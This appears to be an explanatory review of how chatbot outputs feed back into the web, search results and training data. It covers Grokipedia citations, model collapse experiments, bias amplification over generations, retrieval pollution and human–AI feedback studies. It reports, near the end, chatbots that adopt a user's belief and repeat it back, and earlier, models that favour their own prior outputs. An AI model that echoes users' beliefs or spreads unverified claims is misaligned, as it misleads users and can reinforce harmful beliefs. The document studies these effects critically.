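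A far larger benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on the same 75 questions about Russian propaganda in three languages (The Decoder, *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*). The models could not search the web, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), so their answers depended on their weights and the question. Anthropic's models took six of the top ten places. The model that scored the answers was also Anthropic's and might have favoured answers like its own, although Estonian disinformation experts had checked its scoring.

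With this design, researchers can compare a developer's successive models without interference from changing search results. They can also test old models today, because the weights stay the same. But new versions of a model differ in size, training text and chatbot training all at once, so a worse result from a newer model doesn't show that it was trained on more propaganda.

Live search is harder to study in retrospect, since nobody can rerun last year's search results unless someone saved them. An auditor could save the retrieved pages each time and later give each set to both the old and the new model. With invented figures, the rates of false answers might look like this:

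| | Pages saved in January | Pages saved in July |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 10% | 25% |
| July's model | 12% | 28% |

The full table shows that January's model would have done nearly as badly with July's pages, so most of the rise from 10% to 28% came from the search results. An ordinary audit would report only the rise, and its readers might conclude that the chatbot had learned more propaganda. Asking both models the same questions without any pages would show whether their own answers had also shifted.

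Repeating the same questions in an audit can change what the audit measures. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Published fact-checks also make questions easier by supplying information that was missing. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found such articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training text. A chatbot could therefore improve on last year's questions and remain just as vulnerable to new ones. To track a chatbot over several years, an auditor needs to keep some questions secret and compare them each time with a new set of equally obscure claims.

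## Model outputs that return as sources

A chatbot's mistake can become a source for later answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a travel writer that a small museum closed in 2019, although it is still open. The writer repeats this in an article, and two other sites use a chatbot to reword the article. When another user asks about the museum, a search tool finds three pages with the same false claim, all derived from the first chatbot's error. If a developer later trains a model on those pages, the claim can also enter the model's weights.

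A model's claim returns as a source only if someone publishes it and a later model reads and repeats it. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time.

### How much of the web models now write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019. They used detectors of machine-written text and corrected for errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published such text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

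Some parts of the web contain much more of this text than others. The estimated share is 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It is about 30% for .com sites and 6% for American government and university sites. Sites that few others link to have a share of 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the most heavily linked sites.

The 24% figure does not measure how many claims on the web came from models. A plumber who writes his own page and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar adds to the figure, even if the chatbot adds no claims. The share may also be very different in filtered training text or among pages about a single claim.

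Estimates of AI use vary widely by type of site. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites estimates of over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora.

### Chatbots that cite machine-written pages

Search tools do return machine-written pages. For *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to about 1,000 questions. A commercial detector labelled 38.9% of them as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for the best product, business or place of some kind, and marketers write heavily about these subjects. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the June figure was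 27.5%. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm, and the percentages come from one detector and are not corrected for its errors.

The best-documented case concerns Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk’s Grokipedia for answers* (Divya, 2026) describes *Guardian* tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times. In one answer, the model made stronger claims than Wikipedia does about the Iranian government's links to a telecom company. In another, it repeated a claim that the *Guardian* had already debunked, about the historian Richard Evans's role in the David Irving libel trial.

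The *Guardian* asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions, according to a Greek news report, Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT αντλεί απαντήσεις από την Grokipedia του Ίλον Μασκ*. The report adds that Claude also seems to have cited Grokipedia. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on subjects where the site's errors are well known, such as the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. As with the Pravda sites, the citations appeared mostly on obscure questions. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits Grokipedia with finding details in little-known parts of the internet, which may be why search tools return it when other sources contain little on a subject.

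In this case, a machine-written page supplied a false claim to another company's chatbot. Grokipedia may have taken the claim from a page that a person wrote, so a model may not have invented it. The case also isn't evidence that such citations are common. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing company Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

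### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation can show when this kind of feedback would change the balance between a true claim and a false one. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the real web. Let q be the share of texts about a fact that state the false version, and let q₀ be that share among texts by people. In each round, models write a share a of the texts. After training on texts in which the false share is q, they state the false version in a share f(q) of their own. Then

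q(next) = (1 − a)·q₀ + a·f(q).

If models copy the proportions in their training text exactly, f(q) = q. The false share then stays at q₀ no matter how much text models write, because the models add true and false statements in the same ratio as people do.

Software that runs models often favours the likelier answer. At a temperature of 0.5, f(q) = q²/(q² + (1 − q)²), which exaggerates the majority. If models write half of the texts (a = 0.5), the false share changes as follows:

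| Round | False share starts at 0.60 | False share starts at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When model outputs return as sources, they make the most common claim more dominant, whether it is a fact most people have right or a misconception most people repeat. Neither the true version nor the false one disappears, because people still write half of the texts.

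The size of the effect depends heavily on a, especially near an even split. At a = 0.24, the estimated share for the whole web, a false share of 0.60 rises only to 0.64, and one of 0.51 hardly changes. At a = 0.8, a false share of 0.51 rises to 0.89. A small lead that would hardly grow today could therefore become a large majority on a subject people had mostly stopped writing about.

If chatbot training teaches models to reject a common misconception, f(q) is lower than q and the loop shrinks the false share. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports a similar effect for toxic language. Models completed sentences using beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. Their completions were less toxic than their training data, so feedback made later output less toxic. The paper also derives an upper limit on how far a loop can amplify a bias.

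Because f(0) = 0, the formula can't produce a falsehood that is absent from the training data, but real models can. GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, although presumably few of its training documents made that claim. Once someone publishes an answer like that, q is above zero.

### Repeated training and the loss of rare content

The formula also leaves out chance. Suppose a little-known claim appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model that copies the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The probability that none contains the claim is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those texts, neither it nor the models after it can learn the claim.

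In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations. The output became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original text. They called this model collapse. Druck and Smith summarise two causes. A finite sample misses some of what a model could have written, and each new model fits its training text imperfectly, so the errors build up.

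That result applies when each generation of text replaces the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse did not occur. The web is closer to the second case because old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear.

Later work has added qualifications. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data is still worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of the accumulated text is synthetic. It describes an alternative that adds only the newest model's output to the real data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in every round.

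Losing rare content is a different problem from the spread of a particular false claim. Chance can remove a rare falsehood as easily as a rare truth, and a false claim can spread without any visible decline in a model's writing. Keeping the original data protects against the loss of rare content but not necessarily against the spread of a false claim. Suppose each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, nobody deletes anything, and people write nothing new. With the same temperature as before, a false claim that starts in 60% of the texts would appear in 78% after five generations and 86% after ten, when the human texts would make up only one-eleventh of the total.

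### Bias over five generations

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own output strengthens stereotypes. They first trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, which replaced the old set in the next round of training. They did this five times.

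In one version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of each real biography and wrote the rest, about half of the text. In the other, it was given three real examples and wrote a whole biography. The researchers also varied whether each round continued training the same model or restarted from an earlier point.

In the bias test, each model chose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The gap score rises when a model identifies the real profession more reliably for one gender than for the other. It was 13.18 after training on the human biographies. The table also gives final scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions on which the model initially scored 42.14%.

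| Training and writing method | Gap after 1 round | Highest gap | Gap after 5 rounds | MMLU after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continues real openings | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08% |
| Same model, writes from examples | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63% |
| Restarted model, continues real openings | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14% |
| Restarted model, writes from examples | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31% |

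Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first-round results support this, since the gap rose by about 3 to 4 points in every version while MMLU scores changed by less than two points. The changes also followed existing stereotypes, as would be expected if the loop strengthens whichever association is already strongest. Models linked nursing more strongly to women and professorships more strongly to men.

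Evidence that the bias keeps growing is weaker. When a restarted model continued real openings, the gap reached 17.51 in the first round and then moved between 14.15 and 18.34 without a clear trend. In another version, the gap fell almost to its starting value, though by then the model did no better on MMLU than guessing. According to the paper, restarting the model weakens the effect, but among models that wrote from examples, the restarted one ended with the larger gap.

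Other measures also conflict. In the version with the highest gap, the score on one stereotype benchmark doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, while how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. The paper also reports that the models became better at predicting text, but this was measured on each round's own training text. Text from a model is often easier for a similar model to predict, so the improvement may not extend to human writing.

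These results concern stereotypes in one small model. To test whether a false factual claim spreads in the same way, researchers could plant one at 40% in one set of texts and 60% in another, then repeat the training for several generations. If the calculation above is roughly right, the claim should become less common in the first set and more common in the second.

### Machine-written pages in search results

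A retrieval loop can work much faster than a training loop, because a new page can reach a chatbot's context window within days. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how easily machine-written pages displace others in search results. For each of 1,000 questions, they found ten web pages through Google, then added 20 machine-written articles one at a time. A small GPT-5 model wrote these articles by combining the original pages and adding keywords that search engines would match.

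When the added articles made up 67% of the pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, both with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by matching words, and with a language model. When they made up half the pages, they filled 68% of the top ten with BM25 and 76% with the language model.

The answers stayed about as accurate. Accuracy went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the system loses its human sources while its accuracy looks fine. But the added articles were right more often than the originals (67% against 52%), probably because each combined several pages. Still, agreement among them is weak evidence that a claim is true. If three of the original pages share an error, 15 of the new articles might repeat it, and a reader would see 18 pages in agreement.

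A second test used another set of articles, which contained plausible but wrong names and numbers. With BM25, these articles filled 24% of the top ten places when they made up half of the pages, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, and the final answers rarely cited them under either method. The researchers infer that language models are good at suppressing such articles. But unlike the first set, these articles were not based on the original pages, so they may have matched the questions less well. A fairer test would insert one wrong fact into the well-optimised articles and see whether the ranker still kept them out.

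Druck and Smith tested what happens when a model's answers become sources for its later answers, which the previous experiment did not do. They gave a model web pages about a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and had it answer ten times. They then turned one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked again. They also ran a version that replaced all the pages at once, and one in which new articles competed with the original pages in a search.

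The runs covered 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6% of 1,528 runs, the answers ended up essentially identical, either naming the same things or paraphrasing one another. This did not happen when the researchers added no model-written articles. Among questions that compared products, people or places, about 3% had uniform answers at the start. That rose to 23% after one page was replaced with a model-written article, and only to 29% after every page was replaced.

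The models cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers accounted for the articles' quality. The researchers suggest that a model prefers its own answer in its own style. If so, a model can give extra weight to a claim just because an earlier copy of itself wrote it.

Chance partly determined which answer survived. xQc appeared in half of the first ten answers about streamers and in every answer after five rounds. In a run about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at the start and in none by the tenth round. When each round produces only a few articles, chance can push out even a leading claim. The simple formula leaves out this effect and would have predicted that a unanimous choice would last.

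The experiment is an extreme case, because people published nothing new while it ran and one model wrote all the new articles. The researchers also left out questions with a single correct answer, so they did not test whether a false claim would spread. Their results are most relevant to slant. For example, a chatbot that once recommended a range of restaurants might settle on the same five for everyone, though the ones it drops may be no worse.

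### What model outputs do to people

People who pick up a model's bias can feed it back to models through their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

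A new set of 50 people then judged 300 groups, seeing the program's answer after giving their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before seeing any of its answers, 56.3% on average during the task (d = 0.84, a large effect by the usual standard), and 61.4% in the last block. Because they judged each group before seeing the program's answer for it, they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

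People who instead saw other people's answers showed no such change. Part of the difference came from what participants were told about the source of the answers. When the researchers said the program's answers came from a person, "more sad" judgements rose only to 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as a program's, the figure was 54.6%.

The researchers also found out why the program exaggerated the bias, and that it did so most when the evidence was poorest. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. The faces didn't help it predict these labels, so its best strategy was to always give the more common answer. A language model does the same when its software always picks the more likely of two answers. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the program's bias stayed at 3%.

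In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. A program that overestimated this by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). An accurate program made their estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were the same size.

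A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46).

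In these experiments, a program trained on people's judgements went on to change people's judgements, but the researchers did not train a second program on the changed ones. The experiments also don't establish how long the changes last. They tested perception and social judgement, so they can't show whether a chatbot that repeats a false statement makes people more likely to believe it.

Repetition generally raises truth ratings, a pattern called the illusory truth effect, so people may find false statements more believable when chatbots repeat them. It appears that no one has tested whether the effect is stronger or weaker for chatbots than for other sources. Researchers could show participants the same false statements from chatbot answers once or five times, attribute them to a person for half of the participants and to a chatbot for the rest, and collect truth ratings a week later. Comparing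 one reading with five would show the effect of repetition, and comparing the attributions would show whether the source matters.

A chatbot can also adopt a user's belief and repeat it back. Dohnány and colleagues propose that this can strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users, because a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other over long conversations. They offer a framework for explaining such cases but do not measure how common they are.

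### Where the loop can be broken

Filtering machine-written text out of training data would lower a, the models' share of the texts. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar step for search, flagging suspect pages before they enter an index. But it is hard to tell which pages to remove. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the machine-written texts in languages other than English, so a developer who relied on it would leave most of the machine-written text in those languages in the training data. A filter also removes accurate pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

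Watermarks could make detection easier. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can recognise later. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of machine-written commercial pages, cites a text watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in 2026. It also cites research on how paraphrasing gets machine-written text past detectors. That research recommends comparing texts with a stored record of a model's output. A company could use such a record to keep its own models' output out of their training data, but could not use it to identify output from another company's models.

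Records of where a page came from would help most in retrieval. If those records showed that 15 articles derived from three pages, the software could give the model only those three pages. It would have to do this before the model reads anything, because adding a note about each page's origin might not be enough. When models compared conflicting tables, they responded strongly to a second copy even though it came from the same user.

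Retained human text limits how far the loop can go. In the formula, the false share can never exceed (1 − a)·q₀ + a, which is about 0.70 when a = 0.24 and q₀ = 0.60, even if every model states the false claim every time. Web archives from before 2022 contain very little machine-written text, so developers already have a large stock of human writing. But it includes the misconceptions people already had, and it doesn't cover later events, so developers also need enough new human writing to keep a from rising.

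All of these measures assume that a model's claims appear only in text written by a model. The travel writer in the opening example may write every word of the museum article herself and still repeat the model's false claim. A detector would correctly classify the article as human, it would carry no watermark, and a developer would add it to the retained human text. In the formula, her article raises q₀, the share that is supposed to keep the loop stable. Only checking the claim itself, for instance by phoning the museum, would catch the error.
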